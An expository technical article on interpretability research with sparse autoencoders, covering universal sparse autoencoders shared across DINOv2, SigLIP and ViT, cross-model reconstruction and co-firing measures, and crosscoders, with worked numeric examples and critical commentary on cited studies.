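# Shared sparse dictionaries across vision encoders, text encoders and multimodal models

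## What is a shared dictionary, and what can "shared" mean?

A shared dictionary is a single list of concepts that researchers learn from the inner workings of several neural networks at once, or from images and text together, so that entry 500, for example, stands for the same thing in every network. The concepts can be as simple as the color blue or as specific as the face of a dog. Researchers use these lists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Studying one list for five models takes less work than studying five lists. If entry 500 means "dog face" both in a model trained on labeled photographs and in one trained on captions, that is also evidence about how different networks come to represent the same world. However, training the dictionary usually pushes the networks' concepts onto the same entries, so the agreement in the finished list may come from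 the networks or from the dictionary's training.

### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called an activation. Image models usually compute one activation for each small patch of the picture, and language models compute one for each word or piece of a word. Each position in the list is called a neuron. The obvious way to find out what a network represents would be to look at the images that give each neuron a high value.

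This mostly fails, because single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of neurons in CLIP, an image-and-text model, that have high values for both cellphones and rulers. The common explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept becomes a direction, meaning a particular mix of many neurons, and the mixes overlap. In a network with two neurons and three concepts, for example, a ruler might give the activation (1, 0), a parrot (0, 1) and a cellphone (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both the ruler and the cellphone, so we can't tell the two apart from that neuron alone.

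### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the directions. It works on the activations of a larger network, which stays fixed. It holds a long list of vectors, the dictionary, usually with more entries than the activation has neurons, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of just a few of them. A numbered entry is a latent, and the vector that belongs to it is a dictionary vector. In the form that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes, the computation runs like this:

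- Encoder: z = TopK(W(x − b)). The matrix W gives every latent a score for the activation x. The TopK rule keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result z is the code, and the latents that remain active are its support.
- Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b. Each active latent contributes its dictionary vector, a column of D, multiplied by its value.
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Training adjusts W, D and b to make it small.

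Suppose the two-neuron network's three concept directions serve as both the dictionary and the encoder vectors, with b = 0 and K = 1. For an activation of (3, 3.5), the ruler latent is 3, the parrot latent is 3.5 and the cellphone latent is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4.6. TopK keeps only the largest, so the code is (0, 0, 4.6). This code represents the activation as a cellphone, whereas reading each neuron separately would suggest a ruler and a parrot. The decoder returns 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68), and the loss is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

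Earlier SAEs penalized the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty) instead of using TopK. This penalty also shrinks values that should stay large. TopK removes that bias and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores each neuron or latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In each CLIP layer tested, the best neuron scored 0.01. In SAEs with no more latents than the layer has neurons, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and the best latents in larger dictionaries scored higher. People asked to pick the more uniform of two sets of images chose the higher-scoring set 79% of the time. Because these figures cover only the best neuron or latent in each case, they are weak evidence about a typical latent.

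The standard measure of the reconstruction itself is R², the share of the variance in the activations that it explains:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and one that is no better than predicting the mean gives 0. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than predicting the mean.

### The encoders

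Studies in this area use the same few networks repeatedly, and most of them are Vision Transformers (ViTs). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. A ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes a sequence of words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In comparisons between models, "the ViT" usually means a supervised one, trained to classify labeled photographs from the ImageNet collection.

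Meta's DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, *DINOv2*, 2023) learned from images only, without labels or captions. It was trained to produce consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture and to make correct predictions about hidden patches. CLIP (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) learned from 400 million images with accompanying text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together while pushing mismatched ones apart. SigLIP (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, 2023) is trained in a similar way, but with a simpler loss that is computed separately for each pairing of an image and a text. The text models therefore include the text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained together with images, and language models trained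 only on text.

Both families have successors. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes SigLIP 2 as the usual image encoder in models that answer questions about pictures, and DINOv3 as stronger for tasks that need a prediction at every point of the image, such as outlining objects.

The meaning of a shared concept depends on how the models were trained. SigLIP and CLIP both learned from captions, so a concept they share may simply be one that people write captions about. Finding the same concept in both DINOv2 and a text-only language model would be much more surprising.

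### Why latent 500 in one dictionary is not latent 500 in another

If we train one SAE on DINOv2 and another on SigLIP, there is no reason to expect latent 500 in the first to have anything in common with latent 500 in the second. The numbering comes from the random weights at the start of training. Reordering the latents, together with their rows in W and columns in D, leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so the loss favors no particular order. Two training runs on the same activations could therefore learn the same dictionary but number its latents differently, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) points out.

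Separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learn partly different dictionaries, so reordering the latents is not enough to make them match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found just 30% of the latents in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap when they trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. They counted a latent as found again when another run had a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). About 52% of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, 10% in almost none, and the average latent in about three quarters of them. That average is the figure most comparable to the 30%,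 but the two studies used different base models and dictionary sizes, so neither number measures the reproducibility of SAEs in general.

The most used latents recur most reliably between seeds. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, SigLIP and two similar models. Between seeds, the average similarity of matched dictionary vectors was only 0.16 over all 4,096 latents, but 0.92 over the 512 most used, which carried 99% of the total weight in the codes. The rare latents in GPT-2 are also partly consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable ones span much the same region of the activation space in every run, although each run divides that region differently. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In their comparison, the older type with the L1 penalty had 81% stable latents, but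 it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

This sets a baseline for comparing different models. If two dictionaries of the same network match only partly, a partial match between dictionaries of DINOv2 and SigLIP doesn't prove that the two networks represent the world differently.

Activations from different networks often have different numbers of dimensions, which leaves the cosine between their latents' directions undefined. Even with equal dimensions, the cosine wouldn't be a reliable comparison, because each network's coordinates are arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow (2026) note in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that one can re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates and undo the change in the following layers without changing what the network computes. Latents from different networks therefore have to be compared either by the inputs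 that activate them or by their directions after fitting a map from one network's space to the other's.

### Matching after training

The first approach, post-hoc matching, was to leave the models unchanged and look for matches between them afterwards. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) did this with single neurons in eight vision models, five that take images as input and three that generate them. A generator produced 1,600 images, and the other models processed them. For every pair of neurons, the method computed how strongly their values rose and fell together across all images and all positions within an image. It kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches, and it linked the pairs from several models through the generator. This typically yielded only around 50 concepts, among them object contours, the color red, and a fish or a hand in pictures of anglers. Because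 every match ran through the generator, the method could not find a concept that had no neuron of its own there.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, have since repeated the search in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The number of matching neurons grows more slowly than the models do. A pair of models with ten times as many neurons has roughly three to five times as many matches. Untrained networks had hardly any matches and showed no trend with size, so the matches reflect something the networks learned and are not a product of the search.

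Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, moved from single neurons to concepts spread over many neurons, which they called Rosetta Concepts. In four video models, they grouped regions of video with similar activations, treated each group as a concept, and compared concepts by how much their regions overlapped. They found 40 sets of four concepts, one from each model, with an average overlap of 17.1%, against 0.6% for all possible sets of four. The procedure discarded every set with an overlap below 15%, so the average of the remaining sets had to be at least 15%, which makes the contrast less impressive. The better evidence for shared concepts is that 40 sets passed the filter at all, along with the paper's example, in which all four models follow a moving object.

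Post-hoc matching leaves each model's units unchanged, and the researcher decides only when to call two of them alike. Its drawbacks are that the number of combinations grows rapidly as models are added, and that a list of pairs gives no way to translate one model's activations into another's. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) raised both problems and proposed training a single dictionary for all the models from the start. This is enforced sharing, because the training pushes the models toward common latents.

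This interest in common concepts draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. If it is right, a shared dictionary should mostly record similarities that already exist between the networks' representations.

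### Four meanings of "shared"

A concept in such a dictionary can be shared between two sources (two models, or images and text) in four senses, and people often conflate these senses.

1. The same latent number is active. For the same image, or for an image and its caption, latent 500 is above zero in both codes. This is co-firing.
2. One source's code predicts the other's activation. The code comes from model A, the decoder belongs to model B, and R² measures how much of B's activation the result explains. This is cross-reconstruction.
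3. The dictionary vectors point the same way in a common space. CLIP's image and text encoders already have such a space. For most other pairs somebody has to fit a map first, and the more freedom the map has, the less a good fit proves.
4. Changing the concept has the same effect in both models. Adding the vector for "elephant" to the activations makes both of them more likely to answer "elephant".

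Murphy and Brostow give a case in which the third and fourth both hold. They fitted a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, between a language model that has only processed text and a model that answers questions about pictures. They fitted it on 1,446 words, which did not include "dog" or "elephant". Then they took the difference between the text model's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it, and added it to the picture model's activations for a photo of a dog. The model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". They did not use a sparse dictionary, so there were no latent numbers to compare.

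The first meaning can also hold without any of the others. Suppose latent 500 is active in two image models, A and B, for all four photographs of a dog on a lawn, so the co-firing is perfect. But its value follows the size of the dog in A and the size of the lawn in B. Suppose the values are 1, 3, 1, 3 in A and 1, 1, 3, 3 in B, and B's activation is its value times one dictionary vector. Reconstructing B from A's code gives errors of 0, 2, 2 and 0, for a squared error of 8. Guessing B's mean of 2 for every photograph gives a squared error of 4, so R² is 1 − 8/4 = −1. In a common space with one axis for dogs and another for lawns, the two dictionary vectors are orthogonal. Turning latent 500 up pushes A's output toward dogs and B's toward lawns.

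If we add four photographs of the open sea, with latent 500 at zero in both models, B's mean drops to 1 and the squared error of always guessing that mean rises to 12. R² rises to 1 − 8/12 = 0.33, even though the models haven't changed. A modest positive R² between two models can therefore come from little more than latents that switch on for the same pictures.

Something like the dog and lawn example happens in practice. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compared ways of linking the layers of one language model. In one variant, all layers used the same encoder weights, so they shared the same latent numbering by construction. They then measured how much each latent's connections to the next layer concentrate on its five strongest partners. In GPT-2 Small the figure was 18.5%, below the 20.6% for ordinary SAEs with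 no link between layers. Their main method, which trains each layer's code to predict the next one, reached 49.5%, but they acknowledge that this lead is partly built in because the training optimizes for nearly the same thing as the measure. Layers of one model are also an easier case than two different models, so the failure of common numbering here is stronger evidence against relying on it across models.

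Predicting a model's activations well also doesn't guarantee the same effect on its output. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined the early layers of SigLIP 2 to the later layers of DINOv2 through a small trainable connector. Even when they trained the connector to reproduce DINOv2's activations closely at the joint, the final outputs drifted well away from DINOv2's, especially when the joint was early in the network. After further training on an image classification task, the model joined at layer 2 reached 35.8% accuracy with this connector, compared with 53.8% when the connector had first been trained to match DINOv2's final output. At layer 22 of 24, both versions reached about 72%. Small errors apparently grow as they pass through the remaining layers, so an equally accurate prediction preserves the output better late in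 the network than early.

In both senses of "shared", dictionary vectors can match in direction without having the same effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an example caused by a bug in a toy model experiment. Software for matching dictionary vectors often ignores the sign of the cosine, since a vector and its opposite lie on the same line. One vector matched this way pointed backwards, so steering along it pushed the output into a range that the model cuts off, and the measured effect was exactly zero.

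*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports the opposite case, a common effect without a common direction. Xing, Liu and colleagues derived vectors for six emotions from stories, and again from pictures, inside each of three models that handle both. The two vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet when they added the vectors to the activations for a photo of a face, both kinds raised the model's probability for the intended emotion by similar amounts and lowered it for the others. Even a cosine of 0.2 is much higher than two random vectors would usually have in thousands of dimensions, where it would be very close to 0. Possibly both vectors have a component along the direction that affects the later layers, and differ in components that don't affect them.

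## How does a universal sparse autoencoder find concepts common to several vision models?

A universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) is a group of sparse autoencoders, one for each model, that share a numbered list of latents. Each model keeps its own encoder and decoder, so each latent has a separate dictionary vector in each model's activation space. Thasarathan and colleagues tried the USAE on three image models, and researchers who propose newer shared dictionaries still use it as a baseline.

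### The training loop

Let x_j be the activation that model j computes for an image patch. With M models, each training step runs like this:

- Draw one model at random and call it i.
- Encode its activations: z = TopK(W_i(x_i − b_i)).
- Decode this one code with every model's decoder: x̂_j = D_j z, for j = 1 to M.
- Add up the errors of all M reconstructions: L = Σ_j ‖x_j − D_j z‖.
- Update encoder i and decoder i to lower L. All other encoders and decoders stay as they are.

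This is a compromise between encoding with all the models at every step, which would take too much memory and computation, and training on one random pair of models at a time, which Thasarathan and colleagues found converged slowly.

Decoder j appears only in the j-th term of the loss, and training changes it only in steps that draw model j. DINOv2's decoder therefore learns only from DINOv2's codes, not from SigLIP's. (This assumes that gradients are reset before each step, a detail missing from the published pseudocode.) Only the encoders are trained to make codes work across models. When a step draws SigLIP, its encoder must produce a code that the other models' decoders, as they currently stand, can turn into the right activations.

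Suppose that early in training, SigLIP's encoder activates latent 12 for dog faces, but in DINOv2's decoder the vector for latent 12 points toward grass and the vector for latent 500 points toward dog faces. When SigLIP's encoder processes a patch with a dog's face, DINOv2's decoder returns grass, so the error is large. The update then lowers latent 12 in SigLIP's encoder for such patches and, if latent 500 is also active, raises latent 500. After many such steps, both models use latent 500 for dog faces.

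DINOv2's decoder fits DINOv2's own codes, so SigLIP's encoder can most reliably lower DINOv2's error by outputting the code that DINOv2's encoder would have produced for the same patch. The loss thus favors co-firing but doesn't require it. After training, each encoder still selects its own K latents, which can be entirely different for two models given the same patch. The only constraint linking the directions of SigLIP's and DINOv2's dictionary vectors for latent 500 is that both vectors have to work with similar codes.

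### Three models and one grid of patches

Thasarathan and colleagues trained their USAE on final-layer activations from DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised ViT. They used ImageNet's training images for training and kept the validation images for measurement. The dictionary has 6,144 latents, eight times the 768 dimensions of the widest activations. Training took about three days on a single GPU.

Decoding one model's code into another model's activation makes sense only if both activations represent the same part of the image. DINOv2 and the ViT also compute a class token, an extra activation for the whole image. SigLIP has none, so the researchers removed it from the other two. They then interpolated DINOv2's grid of activations to match the other models' 16-by-16-pixel patches. Finally, they standardized each model's activations, using the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 samples, so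 that the model with the largest activations would not dominate the summed loss.

The universal sparse autoencoder uses an L1 loss, the sum of absolute errors, instead of the usual squared error because it made training smoother and the latents easier to interpret. This L1 loss is unrelated to the L1 penalty in older SAEs.

The researchers picture eight latents, which represent yellow, blue, the background behind birds, thin wiry objects, bolts of metal or rubber, dog faces without the eyes, open animal jaws and the faces of animals in a group. In heatmaps of the same photographs, all three models activate these latents in matching places. The researchers chose the eight from the 100 latents that contribute most to the reconstructions, so these examples show that good shared latents exist but may not be typical. They could not interpret a small percentage of the latents.

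### How well does one model's code predict another's activations?

The main numerical test is cross-reconstruction. Thasarathan and colleagues encoded the validation images with one model, decoded the codes into each of the three activation spaces, and measured R²:

| Code from | R² for SigLIP's activations | R² for DINOv2's activations | R² for the ViT's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
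| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Ordinary SAEs, each trained on one model, reach an R² of about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for SigLIP and the ViT. Sharing the latents lowers R² very little for DINOv2 and by about 0.1 for each of the other two.

The six cross-model values average 0.33, and another model's code explains 42% to 58% as much of a model's variance as its own code does. If the encoders numbered their latents independently, the values would be around zero or below, so the encoders have learned to use many latents in compatible ways. Their success may depend on the details of training, since *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) later reported a cross-model average of only 0.20 for a USAE on the same three models.

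An R² of 0.33 is hard to judge on its own. Training minimizes almost exactly this error, so we should expect at least a positive value whenever one model's activations carry any information about another's. As in the dog and lawn example, a modest positive R² can also come from latents that merely switch on for the same pictures. A useful comparison, which Thasarathan and colleagues don't report, would be a linear regression from one model's activations straight to another's, without a dictionary. If the regression also explained about a third of the variance, the sparse code would be capturing nearly everything that is linearly predictable, but if it explained two thirds, the shared latents would be missing half of it.

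The dictionary also works on pictures unlike those in ImageNet. Thasarathan and colleagues applied it without further training to DTD, a collection of textures, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. These values are for each model's own code:

| Model | ImageNet | DTD | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| ViT | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

DINOv2 loses little of its R² on either collection, while the ViT loses more than a fifth on both. Some latents carry over sensibly. The latent for animals' lower jaws is active on human jaws in CelebA, and one for checkerboards is active on tiles in DTD as well as sudoku grids and crosswords in ImageNet. The researchers call this strong evidence of generalization. That seems fair for reconstruction, with some reservation about the ViT. However, the table does not include cross-reconstruction, so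 the evidence that concepts are still shared between models is that the measures of co-firing follow similar patterns on the new images.

### How often do the models use the same latents?

To measure sharing latent by latent, Thasarathan and colleagues count a latent as firing on a patch when its value exceeds a threshold. Their first measure, firing entropy, shows how evenly a latent's firings are spread over the models. Let p_i be model i's share of all the firings of latent k. Then

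FE_k = −(1 / log M) Σ_i p_i log p_i

With three models, a latent's entropy is 1 if it fires equally often in all three, log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63 if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one.

The histogram of entropy across all latents has one peak at 1 and another at about 0.6. More than 1,000 latents, about a sixth of the dictionary, have the maximum entropy of 1, and few are between 0 and 0.2. The researchers interpret the peak at 0.6 as latents that fire mostly in two of the models. Most of them probably do, but a latent with 80% of its firings in one model and 10% in each of the others also has an entropy of 0.58.

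A bigger weakness of entropy is that it ignores which images a latent fires on. A latent that fires on 1,000 patches of dogs in SigLIP, 1,000 patches of lawn in DINOv2 and 1,000 patches of sky in the ViT gets the maximum score. The score therefore shows only that the models use the 1,000 latents at the maximum equally often, which is a weaker claim than the researchers' phrase "strongly universal concept space" implies.

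The co-fire proportion does take the pictures into account:

CFP_k(i) = (patches on which latent k fires in all M models) / (patches on which it fires in model i)

For the 1,000 latents with the highest energy in each model, the proportion of firings that also occur in both other models on the same patch averages 0.344 in SigLIP, 0.326 in the ViT and 0.266 in DINOv2. This is far above chance. If a latent fired independently on 1% of patches in each model, the proportion would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But even among these latents, which matter most for reconstruction, a typical firing is not common to all three models.

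Thasarathan and colleagues report that the best of these latents, roughly the first 100, fire together 50% to 80% of the time. They take them as a core of concepts that all the networks detect consistently. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) found a comparable core in a USAE trained on four language models. The words that activated a latent most strongly matched across models for the frequently used latents, but much less for the rest.

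Thasarathan and colleagues conclude from DINOv2's lower average that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2, but the measure can't support this because it counts only patches on which a latent fires in all three models. Suppose a latent fires in all three on 300 patches, and in total on 900 patches in SigLIP and 1,200 in DINOv2. Its proportion is 0.33 in SigLIP and 0.25 in DINOv2 because it fires more often in DINOv2. Patches on which it fires only in SigLIP and the ViT are not included in the numerator. If anything, the cross-reconstruction table suggests the opposite conclusion, because the values between SigLIP and the ViT, 0.25 and 0.30, are the two lowest in it, although the second is only 0.01 below the next.

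### Are the most shared concepts also the most important?

One of the paper's main claims is that the most universal concepts are also the most important. Thasarathan and colleagues measure importance by energy, the squared length of a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction:

Energy(k) = ‖(mean value of latent k over all patches) × (its dictionary vector)‖²

The correlation between a latent's energy and its number of co-fires is 0.63 across all latents and 0.89 among those with more than 1,000 co-fires.

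Part of the correlation between energy and co-firing follows from the definitions, because both energy and the number of co-fires depend strongly on how often a latent fires. Suppose two latents have the value 2 whenever they fire, dictionary vectors of length 1 and the same co-fire proportion of 30%. In a set of 100,000 patches, one fires on 10% and the other on 1%. The frequent latent has a mean value of 0.2, an energy of 0.04 and 3,000 co-fires. The rare one has a mean value of 0.02, an energy of 0.0004 and 300 co-fires. The two are equally universal by proportion, but the frequent one has ten times as many co-fires and a hundred times the energy. A dictionary full of such latents would show a strong correlation between energy and co-firing even if concepts common to several models were no more important than others.

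Another problem with the higher figure of 0.89 is that the cutoff of 1,000 co-fires removes any latent that has high energy in one model but hardly ever fires in the others. Such a latent would be the obvious counterexample to the claim.

The loss also encourages this link. Suppose that in a step that draws DINOv2, activating a latent for perspective lines would lower DINOv2's error by 5 and leave the other models' errors unchanged, while activating one for dog faces would lower all three models' errors by 2 each. The perspective latent would reduce the loss more for an SAE trained on DINOv2 alone (5 versus 2), but the dog latent would reduce the joint loss more (6 versus 5). Training therefore shifts the limited number of active latents toward those that help every model, and energy measures how much those latents contribute to the reconstructions. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge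 this selection when they explain their comparison with ordinary SAEs, but not when they present the correlation.

The claim may still be true, since models trained on photographs plausibly agree best on the things that account for most of the variation in photographs. To test it, one could take ordinary SAEs trained on each model separately, match their latents by the patches that activate them, and compare the energy of shared and unshared latents that fire equally often. If the shared latents still had more energy, neither the joint loss nor firing frequency could be the reason. Energy would still only measure reconstruction, though. Testing whether a network uses a concept for its predictions would require removing the concept and observing the change in the output.

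### Latents that only one model uses

Searching for latents with low entropy instead reveals concepts particular to one model. In DINOv2, Thasarathan and colleagues found latents for perspective and depth. Two fire on lines that converge toward a vanishing point. Others fire on scenes seen at an angle from the left or the right, on uphill slopes in the background, on the top faces of boxes, and on the corners of box-shaped objects. The researchers connect these latents to DINOv2's training on crops and hidden patches, since both tasks are easier for a network that represents the geometry of a scene.

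One of SigLIP's own latents fires on star shapes and on the printed word "star", or just some of its letters. Another fires on musical instruments and on written notes. From SigLIP, the USAE received only the image encoder's activations, so the link between a thing and its printed name must come from SigLIP's training on images with captions. This explanation fits the fact that neither the ViT nor DINOv2 was trained on captions.

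Training discourages latents that only one model's encoder activates, so the ones that remain are more credible. If SigLIP's encoder never activates a latent, training never adjusts SigLIP's vector for it. When DINOv2 activates that latent, the unadjusted vector still enters SigLIP's reconstruction and probably makes it worse. DINOv2's encoder will keep using the latent only if it improves DINOv2's reconstruction more than it harms those of the other two models.

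It is harder to establish that the other models lack the concept. If a latent does not activate for SigLIP, then SigLIP's encoder does not use that dictionary entry. SigLIP may still represent vanishing points, perhaps spread over several other latents, or too weakly to be among the K largest. The standard check would be to train a small classifier to detect vanishing points from each model's activations. If it worked much better on DINOv2, the models themselves would differ, not just the way the dictionary divides up their activations. Thasarathan and colleagues rely on example images instead.

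### Making a picture for the same latent in each model

A shared numbering has a practical use that post-hoc matching makes more cumbersome. Activation maximization is an established way of visualizing a part of a network: start from some image and change it step by step so that the chosen neuron or latent becomes as active as possible. Thasarathan and colleagues do this for the same latent in every model, and call it coordinated activation maximization. For latent k and model i, they look for the image

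x*_i = argmax_x [z_k,i(x) − λR(x)]

where z_k,i(x) is the value of latent k when model i encodes image x. The term R(x) penalizes unnatural images, because without it the search tends to end in noise that happens to excite the network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also limit what the search can change. An image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, and they keep the strengths fixed and move only the positions. The result is one synthetic picture per model.

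Synthetic pictures can show differences between models that heatmaps on photographs do not. In the dog and lawn example, photographs could not separate the two models' versions of the latent, but a synthetic picture does not have to contain both a dog and a lawn. For a latent that fires on brown grass, some models' synthetic pictures also contain birds, so the latent apparently responds partly to animals in those models. For curves, crosses and other simple patterns, the shapes are much larger in DINOv2's pictures than in the other two models' pictures.

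The evidence is a small set of pictures that the reader has to judge by eye. An easy extension would be to feed SigLIP's synthetic picture to DINOv2 and check whether the same latent fires. If it did for most latents, the two encoders would agree well beyond the photographs they were trained on. The method also changes only the input, so it cannot test whether adding a latent's vector to the activations would have the same effect on each model's output, which is the most demanding of the four senses of "shared".

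### New concepts or products of the objective?

The comparison with ordinary SAEs bears most directly on whether the USAE discovers concepts or creates them. Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each model and compared its dictionary vectors with those in the USAE's decoder for that model. Both sets lie in the same activation space, so cosine similarities between them are meaningful. The researchers paired the vectors using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one assignment between two lists, and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.5.

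| Model | Vectors with a match | Average cosine, all latents | Average cosine, top 1,000 co-firing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Random vectors | 0% | 0.13 | not reported |

(The paper gives the figures in the third column as the area under a curve of the share of matches at every threshold from 0 to 1. For cosines that aren't negative, this area equals the average.)

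Most vectors in the USAE thus have no close counterpart in the ordinary SAE of the same model. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that universal training discovers concepts that may not emerge in independent training. A plausible explanation is that an SAE has a limited number of latents, so an SAE for one model may leave out a concept that contributes only a little to that model's activations. If the concept contributes a little in all three models, the joint loss includes the gain from all three, which may be enough to give it a latent. In that case, the concept would already have been in each network, and joint training would be better at finding it.

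The other reading is that joint training produces vectors that don't correspond to any concept in the individual models. Each encoder has to produce codes that work for all three decoders, so where the models represent things differently, a latent may be a compromise. Suppose SigLIP has five perpendicular directions for five kinds of vehicle, while the other models have a single direction for all vehicles. A shared "vehicle" latent would push SigLIP's vector toward an equal mix of the five. An equal mix of n perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them, which is about 0.45 for five. None of SigLIP's own concepts would then count as a match, even though the mix is made entirely of them. Whether "vehicle" is a concept of SigLIP's or a summary imposed from outside depends on whether SigLIP's later computations use the mix as a unit. This is hard to test here because the experiment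 covers only the last layer, and little computation follows it.

A good part of the mismatch may have neither cause and simply reflect the usual variation between seeds. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine of about 0.5 between seeds for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, compared with 0.36 between the USAE and the ordinary SAE here. The two experiments differ in their training details, so the difference between these figures is not a reliable estimate of the effect of universal training, but the gap that universal training has to account for is clearly much smaller than the gap between 0.36 and 1. The random baseline shows that the overlap is greater than chance would produce between two sets of 6,144 vectors, but it does not account for variation between seeds.

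The count also seems to include every latent in the dictionary, even those the model doesn't use. A latent that fires in DINOv2 and the ViT but never in SigLIP still has a vector in SigLIP's decoder, and nothing in training pushes that vector to resemble anything. It would count among SigLIP's unmatched vectors and inflate the share of concepts that look new.

Latents that often co-fire across models have closer counterparts in SAEs trained on a single model. The difference is especially large in DINOv2, where the average cosine similarity rises from 0.36 to 0.65 for the 1,000 latents that co-fire most. This suggests that the universal SAE discovered these common concepts rather than creating them through joint training, because an SAE that never received the other models' activations found similar directions. It is weaker evidence that the latents have close counterparts because they are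 universal. Frequent use could also explain the match, since the latents that co-fire most are bound to be frequently used, and Papadimitriou and colleagues found that frequently used latents recur most reliably between seeds of an ordinary SAE.

The missing experiment is to train two ordinary SAEs per model, with the same number of latents but different seeds, and match them in the same way. If the two DINOv2 SAEs also matched on only about a quarter of their vectors, one could infer nothing about universal training from the 26% figure. If they matched much better, the next step would be to train the USAE twice. Unmatched latents that disappeared in the second run would be accidents of training, while those that came back could be either real concepts or stable compromises. A much larger ordinary SAE would help to separate these two, since a concept that a small dictionary leaves out for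 lack of room should appear in a larger one.

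## How does a crosscoder decide which concepts two models share?

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that computes a single code from the activations of several sources together and reconstructs every source from that code. A universal sparse autoencoder, by contrast, computes each code from one model alone. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They used it to follow concepts through the layers of one language model, and to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for a purpose such as chat. Nearly all the evidence on crosscoders comes from language models, and most of it comes from two versions of the same model.

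### One code from all the sources

Let a_m be the activation of model m for some piece of text. The crosscoder works like this:

- Encoder: f = ReLU(Σ_m E_m a_m + b). Each model has its own encoder matrix E_m. The outputs of all the encoders are added up, and ReLU sets negative sums to zero.
- Decoder: â_m = D_m f + b_m. Each model also has its own decoder, so latent i has a separate dictionary vector d_i,m in each model.
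- Loss: L = Σ_m ‖a_m − â_m‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_m ‖d_i,m‖. The first term is the reconstruction error of all the models. The second is an L1 penalty on the latent values, in which each value counts in proportion to the summed lengths of its dictionary vectors. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The crosscoder computes a single code for both models, so latent 500 always has the same value for both. The fact that a latent fires for both models is therefore no evidence that they share a concept. That evidence has to come from the lengths and directions of the dictionary vectors, which the crosscoder learns separately for each model.

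A crosscoder can reconstruct two models well even if they share no concepts. Suppose model A's activations contain only the breed of the dog in a photograph, and model B's contain only the color of the lawn. A crosscoder can use some latents for breeds and others for lawn colors, and reconstruct both models perfectly. A universal sparse autoencoder would fail to reconstruct B's activations from a code computed from A, because that code contains nothing about the lawn. Its cross-reconstruction therefore tests whether one model's activations predict another's, which a crosscoder's ordinary reconstruction doesn't test.

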